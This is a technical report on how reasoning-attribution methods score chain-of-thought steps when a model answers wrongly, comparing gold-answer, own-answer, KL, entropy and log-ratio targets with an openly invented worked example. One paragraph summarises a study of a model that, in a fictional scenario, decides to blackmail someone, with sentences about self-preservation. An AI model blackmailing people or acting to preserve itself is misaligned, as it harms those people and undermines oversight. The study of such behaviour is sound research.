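# Choosing the target quantity in reasoning attribution when the model gets the answer wrong

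## What attribution measures, and which answer it refers to

Reasoning attribution is a family of methods for finding which parts of a language model's written reasoning affect its final answer. Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. An attribution method divides that text into parts and gives each part an importance score, which estimates how much the answer depends on it. Researchers want these scores to debug failed reasoning and to check whether the visible reasoning affects the answer at all.

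In that description, "the answer" is ambiguous when the model gets the problem wrong, because the answer it gave is no longer the correct one. A score can then measure how much a part of the text pushed the model toward the wrong answer it gave, or how much that part moved the model toward or away from the correct answer. The same sentence can rank first on one measure and last on the other. The target quantity, or target, is the number whose change a method attributes to each part of the text.

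### Traces, steps, rollouts and forced answers

A trace is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, and a step is a unit of the trace that receives a score. Researchers have not agreed on a unit. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) cuts traces into sentences, because a sentence is more coherent than a single token (a word or piece of a word) and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cuts at blank lines instead. In its experiments, small Qwen3 models wrote dozens to more than a hundred such steps per problem, and hundreds to more than a thousand with "thinking mode" on.

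A language model normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question can lead to different traces and different answers. Attribution methods use this randomness by taking a trace up to some step and letting the model continue from there to a final answer. Each continuation is called a rollout. The share of each answer among 50 or 100 rollouts from the same point estimates the answer distribution there, which is the set of probabilities of all the final answers the model could still give. Repeating this one step later shows how the extra step changed the distribution.

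Du and colleagues describe a competition geometry problem in which the model twice remarked that it might have made an error, first in the problem setup and later in the coordinates of point A. A reader of the trace could hardly have told the two remarks apart, but the first did not change the probability of the eventual answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

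Rollouts take a lot of compute, and the estimates are noisy. With 50 rollouts, a probability near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 10. This makes a small effect of a single step hard to detect. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting jumps across the whole series of estimates, and count a step as consequential only if they are confident that it moved the probability by more than 10 points. On mathematics problems, fewer than one step in fifty from their smallest model met this criterion.

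A probe that takes less compute is the forced answer, in which the experimenter stops the trace early and makes the model answer at once. In the version in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), the experimenter inserts the marker that closes the model's reasoning, adds the opening words of an answer, and lets the model complete it. Doing this after every step produces a series of intermediate answers, starting with the one the model gives before any reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, sampling is unnecessary. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) converts the model's scores for the four options directly into probabilities.

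A forced answer shows what the model would answer now, and a rollout shows where it is likely to end up. Suppose a solution depends on one calculation that the model always reaches, but only late. Forced answers will be poor at every earlier point, so the steps that led to the calculation will look useless, a limitation that Bogdan and colleagues point out. Rollouts from those earlier points reach the calculation, so the steps get credit. Forced answers are good, however, at showing when an answer forms. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's answer scores at the end of each step and finds that traces typically move from a series of brief guesses to one stable, confident answer, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ends. Later steps leave the probability of the final answer unchanged. Once one answer has nearly all the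 probability, no other answer can gain or lose much either, so the tail of a trace may score close to zero whichever answer is the target.

### Three choices behind every score

The idea of removing something and observing how the output changes predates reasoning models. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 methods for explaining machine-learning predictions and showed that three choices specify each method: how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the effects. A feature here is one piece of the input, such as a patient's age or a patch of an image. Reasoning attribution removes reasoning steps instead.

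Most models cannot run with an input missing, so removing a feature usually means replacing it. Some methods set the feature to zero, some blur it, and others fill the gap with values drawn from the data. For a trace, the experimenter can cut the text off, let the model write something else in place of the step, or insert a handwritten replacement. Methods also differ in how they summarize the effect of removal. The simplest summary is the difference between the model's output with every feature present and its output with one removed. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a feature's contribution over all the combinations of other features it could join. Rollout methods mostly take the difference between results from just before a step and results from just after it.

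These choices are largely independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. They also noted that many researchers had debated how to remove features, but only a few had explicitly considered which behaviour to measure (the choice of target).

Three of the listed behaviours matter most here. *x* is the input, *S* is the set of features that remain, and *F(x_S)* is the model's output given only those features.

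The first behaviour is the prediction, *F(x_S)*, usually the probability of one class of interest. Attributing it shows whether a feature pushes that prediction up or down. The second is the loss against the true label *y*, written −ℓ(*F(x_S)*, *y*), where ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the truth, and the minus sign makes higher values better. Attributing this shows whether a feature makes the model more or less correct. The third, −ℓ(*F(x_S)*, *F(x)*), replaces the true label with the model's own output on the complete input, and shows which features are enough on their own to reproduce that output. The remaining behaviours average a loss, either over the labels that could have occurred for one input or over a whole dataset, though a dataset average describes the model in general and cannot explain a single answer.

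For classifiers with the usual cross-entropy loss, all three quantities can be interpreted in terms of probability. The prediction is the probability of the chosen class. The loss against the label becomes the log-probability of the correct class, so a feature scores well if it raises that probability. The loss against the model's own output becomes a KL divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

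Applied to traces, the second behaviour gives a gold target, named after the gold answer, which is the answer the dataset counts as correct. The third gives a distribution target, because it compares all the answers at once. It is easy to mistake for a score toward the single answer the model gave, which this report calls the own answer. The first behaviour gives an own-answer target only if the "class of interest" is the one the model chose, and the definition doesn't require that. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a shorter paper on the same framework, illustrates the choice of behaviour with the probability of the *true* class. "We explain the prediction" therefore doesn't fully describe a method unless the class is also named.

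Covert and colleagues regard the behaviours as a range of useful perspectives and do not choose one as best. In their analysis, reading the first two as facts about the world, such as the true association between a feature and the outcome, requires assuming that the model is optimal, while the comparison with the model's own output does not. A model that keeps getting a type of problem wrong is probably not optimal, so its scores toward the correct answer describe only how the model responds, which may still be exactly what a developer wants to know.

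### Methods with a target, methods without one, and the usual default

Some attribution methods don't require choosing which answer to explain. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, call a method target-dependent if its scores change when the target changes. Gradient methods are target-dependent because they compute how sensitive a chosen output is to small changes in each input, so someone must choose that output first. Perturbation methods are also target-dependent because they disturb part of the input and record how the probability of a chosen output changes.

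Attention weights are target-insensitive, meaning they are the same whichever answer the analyst wants to explain. They govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. Value zeroing, which blanks out part of the model's internal state and measures how much the representations change, is also target-insensitive. When a trace ends in a wrong answer, these methods produce one ranking of steps, where a target-dependent method could produce several. A single ranking is convenient, but it cannot distinguish a step that led to the error from one that nearly prevented it. Attention weights also do not measure causes, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge when using them.

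By default, target-dependent methods usually explain whatever the model predicted. Sarti and colleagues describe the score or probability of the predicted class as the typical target for gradient methods, and common software follows the same convention. The package pytorch-grad-cam, which draws heatmaps over images, uses the highest-scoring category if the user names no target, according to its *Introduction*. Captum, another attribution library, has an equivalent rule for its language-model tools. According to its *LLM Attribution Classes* page, if the user gives no target, the model generates a response and the library explains that response, by default through its log-probability. A user who keeps the default setting will therefore get an explanation of the wrong answer when the model answers incorrectly.

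### A necessary step can score zero

A surprising score can come from something other than the choice of target. Du and colleagues make this point with Boolean expressions. Suppose a model evaluates "(not (True and False)) or False", and its trace contains the step "True and False is False". The solution depends on this step, because a model that wrote "True" there and carried on consistently would end with the wrong value. But a competent model practically never writes that. If all 100 rollouts from just before the step end in the correct answer, and all 100 from just after it do too, the step's score is zero.

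Changing the target would not help, because the gold answer and the model's own answer are the same here, their probability is 1 before and after the step, and the distribution as a whole does not change. The effect is zero because the method of removal lets the model write the step again or reach the same result another way. Forcing a false statement into the trace might produce a large effect. Du and colleagues defend the zero because the step adds nothing to what one could already predict about the outcome. That seems right for measuring what changed the model's likely outcome, but not for identifying which steps the solution depends on. One compromise is to count only the rollouts in which the model wrote something different in place of the step, but Du and colleagues object that there are very few of these when the model is nearly certain of its next step.

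*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the method of removing a sentence can affect its measured importance, even when the target stays the same. Macar and colleagues studied traces in which a model in a fictional scenario decides to blackmail somebody, and they used KL divergence to measure how much removing each sentence changed the distribution of outcomes. When they resampled a sentence once, all types of sentence came out about equally important. But models often bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later. When Macar and colleagues kept only the rollouts in which the idea never returned, still measuring KL divergence, sentences that laid out a plan stood out, and sentences about the model's self-preservation had almost no effect.

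### What changes when the answer is wrong

A similar problem arises with image classifiers. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) compares methods that produce heatmaps of the image regions behind a classification. It notes that earlier evaluations often used the true label as the target or included only correctly classified images. The study uses the predicted label instead, partly because users often don't have the true label, and partly because scoring toward the true label mixes the quality of the explanation with the accuracy of the model. In one example, a network mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The heatmap for "hammerhead" highlights the shark's tail, so a person can guess what the network confused.

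That heatmap does not show whether the network also detected signs of a tiger shark. *PhaseWin* (2026), a study of a faster way to rank image regions, tests both the predicted class and the true class as targets, using 2,000 misclassified images for each of three classifiers. The test reveals the regions of an image in ranked order and averages the probability of the target class over the process. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the average was 0.64 when the target was the wrong class the model had chosen and 0.43 when it was the true class. The other two classifiers showed similar gaps. A lower average is expected for a class the model did not favour. But the highest probability the true class reached during the process averaged 0.70, so the images often contained usable evidence for the correct answer, which the rest of the image outweighed. These averages do not show how much the two rankings of regions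 differ.

Attribution methods for reasoning traces can also refer to either the correct answer or the answer the model gave. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) values each point in a trace by the probability of reaching the correct answer from there. Du and colleagues define two versions of their score, one that rewards a rollout for being correct and one that rewards it for matching the original trace's answer, and they mostly use the second. They also observe that their score is most informative on problems at the edge of a model's abilities, where rollouts disagree. Wrong answers are common on those problems, so an analyst cannot treat a wrong trace as a rare exception.

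On a correct trace, the two versions agree for every rollout and therefore for every step. On a wrong trace, no rollout can satisfy both. Suppose that a step raises the probability of the model's own answer from 30% to 80%. This leaves at most 20% for the gold answer, but how much the gold answer lost depends on where the extra 50 points came from. If they all came from the gold answer, the step has equal and opposite scores under the two targets. If they all came from other wrong answers, the gold answer may have stayed at 10%, and the step scores zero toward the correct answer even if it contributed more to the error than any other step.

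## One wrong trace scored in several ways

Four steps of an invented trace show how far a gold score and an own-answer score can differ. Scores based on the whole answer distribution rank the steps differently from both.

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of answer *a* just before a step and *q*(*a*) its probability just after. The gold answer is *g*, and the model's own answer is *o*. The probabilities can come from rollouts or forced answers. The formulas are the same either way, but the numbers usually differ.

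### Five formulas

The change in gold probability is

*q*(*g*) − *p*(*g*).

Du and colleagues call this the correctness-based advantage. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much more reward an agent can expect after taking it than before choosing an action. In their version, the action is a reasoning step, and the expected reward is the probability that a rollout ends in the correct answer.

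The change in own-answer probability is

*q*(*o*) − *p*(*o*),

which Du and colleagues call self-advantage. Both advantages run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that the step made the answer in question less likely.

The same subtraction works for any answer the analyst chooses. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a text placed before a question moves a model toward a chosen answer. The simplest version of the score is the change in that answer's probability.

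KL divergence compares all the answers at once:

KL = Σ *p*(*a*) ln [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)],

where the sum runs over every possible answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Swapping *p* and *q* generally changes the result, so the order matters. The formula above measures the distribution before the step relative to the one after it, which is the order Bogdan and colleagues use when they compare rollouts without a sentence to rollouts with it. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) has the opposite order, and so do Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*.

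Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*), which is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. The fall in entropy is

*H*(*p*) − *H*(*q*).

*Think or Not?* (2025) uses this quantity and calls it information gain. It is negative when a step makes the model less certain.

Finally, a contrast target compares the own answer directly with the gold answer. The change in their log-ratio is

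ln [*q*(*o*) / *q*(*g*)] − ln [*p*(*o*) / *p*(*g*)],

and it is positive when the wrong answer gains on the correct one. If each answer is a single token and the model answers at once, this equals the change in the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) makes the same identification between a logit difference and the log-odds of two candidate outputs. On a correct trace, *o* and *g* are the same answer and the log-ratio is always zero, so an analyst has to pick some wrong answer to compare with.

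### An invented trace that ends in 20

Bogdan and colleagues study a trace in which a model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits takes four binary digits. The model starts toward 20, which comes from counting four binary digits for all five 6s, and then recovers.

The following example reuses the two answers, but the trace and all its probabilities are invented, and this time the model does not recover. In step 1 it multiplies five digits by four and gets 20. In step 2 it considers the leading digit but miscounts its bits, which makes 18 more likely and 19 less likely. In step 3 it writes that every digit must count as four bits, and 18 loses most of its probability. In step 4 it writes that it is confident in 20.

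| Point in the trace | Probability of 19, 20, other | Gold change | Own change | KL (nats) | Entropy fall (nats) | Log-ratio change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | .50, .30, .20 | | | | | |
| After step 1 | .20, .70, .10 | −.30 | +.40 | .343 | .228 | +1.76 |
| After step 2 | .05, .70, .25 | −.15 | 0 | .186 | .056 | +1.39 |
| After step 3 | .05, .90, .05 | 0 | +.20 | .226 | .352 | +0.25 |
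| After step 4 | .02, .96, .02 | −.03 | +.06 | .034 | .199 | +0.98 |

Four of the five scores rank step 1 first, so an analyst who wanted only the most important step could have used any of those four. The rankings differ a lot below first place. By size of change, the order is 1, 2, 4, 3 for the gold answer and 1, 3, 4, 2 for the model's own answer. KL gives 1, 3, 2, 4, the fall in entropy gives 3, 1, 4, 2, and the log-ratio gives the same order as the gold answer.

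Step 2 is the most awkward case because it removed three quarters of the correct answer's remaining probability, yet its self-advantage is exactly zero. Anyone looking for where the model lost the solution would want to find this step, but the probability of 20 was .70 both before and after it. Step 3, by contrast, left the correct answer at .05 but settled whether the model would answer 20 or 18.

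Step 3 ranks first by fall in entropy because it leaves one answer with .90 of the probability. Its score would be the same if that answer were 19, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer holds the probability. For example, if a step takes two answers from .90 and .10 to .10 and .90, the favourite changes but the fall in entropy is zero, while the KL divergence is 1.76 nats.

The ranking of the steps also depends on the order of the distributions in KL. Computing KL for the distribution after removal relative to the one before gives the four steps scores of .341, .160, .146 and .025. This swaps the ranks of steps 2 and 3, even though the trace, the method of removal and the probabilities are the same. Two papers that both report "KL importance" may therefore rank the same steps differently.

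The scores also differ in whether they add up to the total change over the trace. The gold changes sum to −.48, which is exactly the fall from .50 at the start to .02 at the end, and the own-answer changes sum to their total change of +.66. The entropy and log-ratio scores also add up, but the KL scores do not, since they sum to about .79 nats while the KL divergence between the starting and final distributions is 1.72. It is therefore wrong to read a step's KL score as its share of a total, although the other four scores can be read that way (some shares may be negative).

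### Probability or log-probability

A gold target can also use the logarithm of the probability, which makes the score ln *q*(*g*) − ln *p*(*g*). The four steps in the example then score −0.92, −1.39, 0 and −0.92. Step 2 now ranks first, and steps 1 and 4 tie, although step 1 lowered the probability of the correct answer by .30 and step 4 by .03. They tie because the logarithm measures relative change, and both steps cut that probability to two fifths of its previous value.

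*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the main argument for working with logarithms. Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run and records how the output changes. The network's components contribute to the logits mostly by addition, but the same contribution of +2 to one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring in probability therefore makes a component look important when the answer's probability happens to be sensitive to small changes in the logits, and unimportant elsewhere.

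The choice of measure can change the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares the two kinds of measure on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With one way of corrupting the input, the ratio showing how strongly effects concentrate on the last token of a sentence's subject was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference.

That argument applies only partly to reasoning steps. It fits forced answers fairly well, since the model computes its answer scores directly from the text so far. It fits rollouts less well, because a step acts through all the sentences the model writes afterwards, and the share of rollouts ending in 19 does not come from a single addition of logits. Changes in probability are also easy to interpret for rollouts. A change of −.30 means about thirty fewer correct answers in a hundred attempts, and −.03 means about three fewer.

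Sampling noise is another reason for caution. With 100 rollouts at each point, the fall from .50 to .20 in step 1 is nearly five standard errors. The fall from .05 to .02 in step 4 is only slightly more than one standard error. It means two correct rollouts instead of five, which could easily be chance. Yet the two steps get the same score on the log scale. If none of the rollouts after step 4 had been correct, its estimated log score would have been minus infinity.

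One way to avoid this problem is to measure the model's probability for the gold answer directly. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) does this with a score called step efficacy. After each step, the method supplies the gold answer one token at a time and averages the log-probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. A step's efficacy is the change in that average. Using the mean rather than the sum doesn't change how steps rank within a trace, because the gold answer has the same number of tokens at every step. But the score describes what the model would answer if it stopped there, so it has the same limits as forced answers in general.

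The sign also needs checking. *Think or Not?* defines a "targeted" information gain for the correct answer. The printed formula is ln [*p*(*g*) / *q*(*g*)], with the earlier probability on top, so a positive value means that the correct answer became less likely. Steps 1, 2 and 4 of the example would all have positive scores.

Taking logarithms affects the two answers differently. For the own answer, the log scores are +0.85, 0, +0.25 and +0.06, in the same order as the plain changes in probability. An answer with probability .90 cannot grow much in relative terms, but an answer at .05, where the gold answer usually is late in a wrong trace, can still shrink by any factor. The log-ratio score is the log change for the own answer minus the log change for the gold answer, so at step 4 almost all of it (0.92 of 0.98) comes from the decline of the gold answer, 19.

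Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures when they disagree. But they warn that it can rise because one answer's logit rose or because the other's fell, so they advise checking the two logits separately. In the example, the log-ratio change of 1.39 in step 2 comes entirely from 19 becoming less likely, and the change of 0.25 in step 3 comes entirely from 20 becoming more likely.

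### When the gold and own-answer targets agree

Probabilities always sum to 1, so the changes across all answers sum to zero. On a wrong trace this means

own change = −(gold change + other change),

where "other" stands for all remaining answers together. In step 2 the other answers gained exactly the .15 that the gold answer lost, which left nothing for the own answer. In step 3 the own answer took its whole .20 from the others.

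When a question has only two possible answers, such as yes and no, and every rollout ends in one of them, the own change on a wrong trace is the negative of the gold change. The steps therefore rank the same by size of score under both targets. On a correct trace, the two changes are identical. In either case, computing the second target adds no information. Rollouts that run out of length or end in something unreadable count as a third outcome.

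With more than two answers, the same identity limits how much the targets can differ. The own change and the negative of the gold change differ by exactly the change in the other answers' combined probability. That change cannot exceed the larger of their combined probabilities before and after the step. If 19 and 20 together hold at least .98 throughout a trace, the difference is at most 2 percentage points, which is well within the noise of 100 rollouts. An analyst can check this with the existing rollouts. In the invented trace, the other answers reach .25, and the scores differ more.

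The limit applies to differences in probability, not log-probability. With only two answers, a fall in the correct answer from .05 to .02 is a log change of −0.92, while the matching rise in the wrong answer from .95 to .98 is a log change of +0.03. With log-probabilities, targeting the correct answer can therefore rank the steps differently from targeting the wrong one, even when there are only two answers. On real traces with many possible answers, the plain probability targets also select different steps. Du and colleagues count about twice as many consequential steps by self-advantage as by correctness-based advantage.

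### What a KL score guarantees

A large change in any one answer forces KL to be large too. The result behind this is Pinsker's inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives in the form

TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

TV, the total variation distance, is the biggest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. A set can contain a single answer. So if the probability of any answer changes by *d*, then TV is at least *d*, and rearranging gives

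KL ≥ 2*d*²,

with KL in nats. In step 1 the own answer rose by .40, which forces KL to be at least .32. The actual value is .343, so the bound is nearly tight there. In step 2 the largest change is .15, the bound is only .045, and the actual value is .186.

The inequality is most useful when KL is small, because it then limits how far any answer's probability can have moved. The KL of step 4 is .034, so no answer's probability moved by more than .13. An analyst with hundreds of steps could use KL to discard those that cannot matter under either probability target, even before choosing which answer to study. This doesn't work for log-probability. Step 4 has the smallest KL of the four, but the log-probability of the correct answer fell as much as in step 1. For KL above 2 nats, the inequality gives a limit greater than 1, which is uninformative because no probability can change by more than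 1.

A large KL, on the other hand, does not imply that the gold answer moved. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL divergence between two versions of a model into a part for correct against incorrect responses and parts for changes within each group. When there is a single correct answer, nothing can change within the correct group, and for a reasoning step the split becomes

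KL = KL(correct or incorrect) + (1 − *p*(*g*)) × KL(among the wrong answers).

The first term treats every answer as either right or wrong. The second compares how probability is distributed among the wrong answers. In the example, for steps 1 to 4, the first term is .223, .140, 0 and .016, and the second is .119, .046, .226 and .017. All of the KL at step 3 comes from probability moving between 20 and the other wrong answers.

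Deng and colleagues derive the same split with the distributions in the opposite order, then score steps by the first term alone. This suits their rollouts, which record only whether each answer was correct. Step 3 would score zero. The first term is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. Step 1 therefore gets a positive score, .193, although it made the correct answer much less likely and they define a critical step as one that shifts the distribution toward the correct answer. The sign of the change in gold probability is needed to tell whether a step helped or hurt.

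Nguyen and colleagues also object to using KL to measure persuasion because it doesn't show direction. If four options each start at .25, a text that makes the chosen option certain changes that option's probability by +.75, while a text that makes a different option certain changes it by −.25. The KL divergence of the new distribution relative to the old is ln 4, about 1.39 nats, in both cases.

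KL can be large even when the probabilities of the gold answer and the model's own answer don't change. At the start of the invented trace, 19 has probability .50 and 20 has .30. Suppose the remaining .20 is split between 18 at .19 and 21 at .01. If a step swaps those last two probabilities, the KL divergence is .53 nats, more than for any step in the table, yet both advantages are zero and the log-ratio and entropy are unchanged. Du and colleagues also criticize KL because shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. The table doesn't show these shifts because it groups all other answers together. Counting them separately could raise its KL values but not lower them.

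## Scoring steps toward the correct answer

One main use of a gold target is to find the step in a wrong trace where the correct answer became much less likely. If the probability of the correct answer falls from .60 to .05 at one multiplication, a developer knows to inspect that step first.

The other main use of gold scores is training. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer penalizes every step of a wrong trace equally, including the steps that were fine. A gold score can separate those steps from the faulty ones. An own-answer score would be a bad reward because, on a wrong trace, it gives the highest scores to the steps that did most to produce the error.

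Gold-target methods differ mainly in which model's probability they use. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2024) describes Math-Shepherd, in which a "completer" model finishes the solution several times from each point in the trace and the score is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. If the completer is the model that wrote the trace, this share is the ordinary rollout estimate of gold probability, and its change from one point to the next is the correctness-based advantage of Du and colleagues. An outcome reward model is a classifier that reads the text so far and predicts whether the model's final answer will be correct, so it needs no completions at scoring time. Neither method needs people to label individual steps, which makes both attractive for training.

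Ton and colleagues instead train a separate model, the supervisor, to read the text so far and predict what the correct answer is.

### Information gain from a supervisor model

In one example from Ton and colleagues, Llama-3-8B had to calculate 3*x*, 2*y* and 3*x* + 2*y* for *x* = 51290 and *y* = 90718. It wrote 153770 for 3*x* instead of 153870, and carried the error through to a sum of 335206. Ton and colleagues turn this trace into four training texts, each containing the question followed by none, one, two or all three of the model's steps. Each text ends with a separator and the correct sum, 335306. The supervisor therefore learns to predict the correct answer even from text that contains a mistake.

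To score a new trace, the method gives the supervisor the text up to each step and records its loss on the gold answer, which is the negative log-probability averaged over the answer's tokens. The score of step *j* is the fall in that loss:

gain(*j*) = ln *s*(*g* | text up to step *j*) − ln *s*(*g* | text up to step *j* − 1),

where *s* is the supervisor's probability for the gold answer *g* (for an answer of several tokens, each logarithm is the average over tokens). It is the log version of the gold target, with the opposite sign to the "targeted" information gain printed in *Think or Not?*. Averaged over many problems, it estimates a conditional mutual information, meaning how much the step adds to what the earlier text already revealed about the correct answer.

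The theorem behind the method concerns operations that a model cannot perform. Ton and colleagues treat a problem as a sequence of basic operations, such as an addition followed by a multiplication, and call an operation unidentifiable if no combination of operations in the model's training data produces it. If step *k* is the first to require such an operation, the model has to do something else there, and its trace diverges from the correct solution. They assume that from that step on, the model's text carries no further information about the correct solution. The gain is therefore zero at step *k* and at every later step, so the step where a run of positive gains drops to zero should be the one the model couldn't perform.

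The assumption already contains much of this conclusion. In the example above, the model got 3*x* wrong and then 2*y* right, and a correct value of 2*y* obviously helps someone trying to work out the sum.

Calling the score "information" is also problematic. The numbers in an arithmetic question fully determine its answer, so a perfect predictor could compute the answer from the question alone and would gain nothing from any step. Gains are positive because the supervisor is a limited predictor, and it predicts the answer more easily when part of the calculation is already done. A stronger supervisor should therefore give smaller gains for the same trace.

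### How well it finds the wrong step

Ton and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated models, each of which applied five operations to a list of five numbers. Each model sometimes failed at one operation and never at the others. Four of the models failed at random, half of the time. The model that failed at step 3 did so exactly when one number in the output of step 2 exceeded 150, so its failures were predictable from that output.

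The methods gave different results on this model's wrong traces. Information gain fell at step 3, where the mistake was. The outcome reward model's prediction fell earlier, at step 2, when the large number appeared. Math-Shepherd's share of correct completions was zero from the start, because every completion failed in the same way. When Ton and colleagues used each score to classify single steps, information gain flagged 98% of the wrong steps and 6% of the correct ones. The outcome reward model also flagged 98% of the wrong steps, but it flagged 54% of the correct ones. Math-Shepherd flagged every step.

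The two baselines worked as intended. They estimate whether the model will end up with the correct answer, and for this model that was determined before step 3. But these estimates do not locate the faulty operation.

The other three experiments used text from real language models. The table gives the average score for each kind of step. For information gain, the score is a change, while for the other two methods it is the estimated probability of success after the step.

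| Test and type of step | Information gain | Outcome reward model | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: 3*x* | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.068 |
| Arithmetic: 2*y* | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.059 |
| Arithmetic: 3*x* + 2*y* (most errors) | 0.027 | 0.24 | 0.0007 |
| GSM8K: addition | 0.99 | 0.46 | |
| GSM8K: multiplication (always wrong) | 0.026 | 0.024 | |
| GSM8K: division | 1.05 | 0.38 | |
| GSM8K: subtraction | 1.06 | 0.013 | |
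| PRM800K: labelled correct | 0.168 | 0.744 | |
| PRM800K: labelled neutral | −0.011 | 0.745 | |
| PRM800K: labelled wrong | 0.058 | 0.734 | |

In the arithmetic test, Llama-3-8B got 80% of the 3*x* steps right, 98% of the 2*y* steps and 42% of the sums. It mostly failed when one number was large and the other small, so here too the failure was largely predictable from the question. The outcome reward model gave the same average score at every step. Math-Shepherd's completions were nearly all wrong before the model had reached the sum, and as a classifier it flagged 86% of the correct steps as wrong. Information gain flagged only 2% of the correct steps, but it missed about half of the wrong ones.

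Ton and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so that every multiplication was wrong. They then filtered the solutions so that each wrong one contained both a multiplication and a subtraction and each correct one contained neither. The outcome reward model's prediction was as low after subtractions as after multiplications, so using it as a training reward would have penalized correct subtractions. Information gain distinguished the two operations on average. It was much less reliable for single steps, flagging 95% of the wrong steps but also 62% of the correct ones.

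Subtraction had the highest average gain of the four operations, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem. In one of the rewritten solutions, Julie is reading a 120-page book. She read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and wants to read half of the remaining pages tomorrow. The solution has 12 × 2 = 46, then 12 + 46 = 58, 120 − 58 = 62 and 62 / 2 = 31. The correct answer is 42. In this solution, and in the other two that Ton and colleagues print, the subtraction comes after a wrong multiplication, so its gain should be zero. A likely reason for the high average is that "120 − 58" reveals the plan of the solution, and a supervisor that is also given the question can follow the plan with better numbers. In another of the printed solutions, the subtraction doesn't use the wrong product.

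PRM800K is the most realistic test because it contains fine-tuned GPT-4 models' solutions to competition mathematics problems, with human labels for each step. Ton and colleagues could not run Math-Shepherd on it because the model is not public. With equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, information gain classified 74% correctly and the outcome reward model 69%. Information gain caught more of the wrong steps (84% against 55%) but also flagged more of the correct ones as wrong (37% against 18%). Its advantage was much smaller than in the experiments where the failures were predictable. The average gains were also out of order, because wrong steps averaged higher than neutral ones.

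### Information peaks

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, also look for information about the correct answer, but inside the model. At every token of a trace, they take the last layer's hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its next token. They pass the correct answer through the same model to get a vector for it, then estimate how strongly the two vectors depend on each other.

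Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of dimensions, so they use a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC):

HSIC = tr(*KHLH*) / (*n* − 1)².

*K* and *L* are tables of pairwise similarities among *n* samples of each variable, and *H* is a matrix that centres them. HSIC is high when samples that are similar in one variable tend to be similar in the other. It has no sign, so it could be high for a hidden state and the correct answer even while that answer was becoming less likely.

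Most tokens had low, steady values, with occasional spikes. Qian and colleagues call a token a peak if its value is more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile, a standard rule for outliers. Across six reasoning models, the average number of peaks per trace ranged from 2.57 in about 508 tokens (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) to 24.54 in about 511 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B). If the values were normally distributed, this rule would flag about 1.8 tokens in 512 by chance, which is far below the Llama count but not far below the Qwen-7B count.

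The average lengths suggest that these traces were incomplete. They lie between 489.80 and 512.00 tokens for all six models, and the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, averages exactly 512.00. Qian and colleagues state no length limit, but a cut at 512 tokens is the obvious explanation. That limit would be short for the competition problems they used. In another of their experiments, a reasoning model's accuracy on the much easier GSM8K problems levelled off only after its budget passed 1,024 tokens. Many of the analysed traces had therefore probably not reached an answer. Such a trace is neither right nor wrong, and it contains no model answer to explain. A gold score can still be computed for it, because the score needs only the answer from the dataset, so the method would not have exposed the problem.

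Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, repeated the peak analysis with limits of 4,096 tokens for two models and 512 for a third, Qwen-7B. The share of problems with any peak was between 87% and 96.5% for Llama-8B in mathematics, code, logic and common sense. For Qwen-7B, it was 63% in mathematics, 1.5% in common sense and zero in logic. Yauw and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen kernel width, the setting that determines how close two vectors must be to count as similar, can destroy the signal. A missing peak is therefore not enough to conclude that the model had lost the correct answer.

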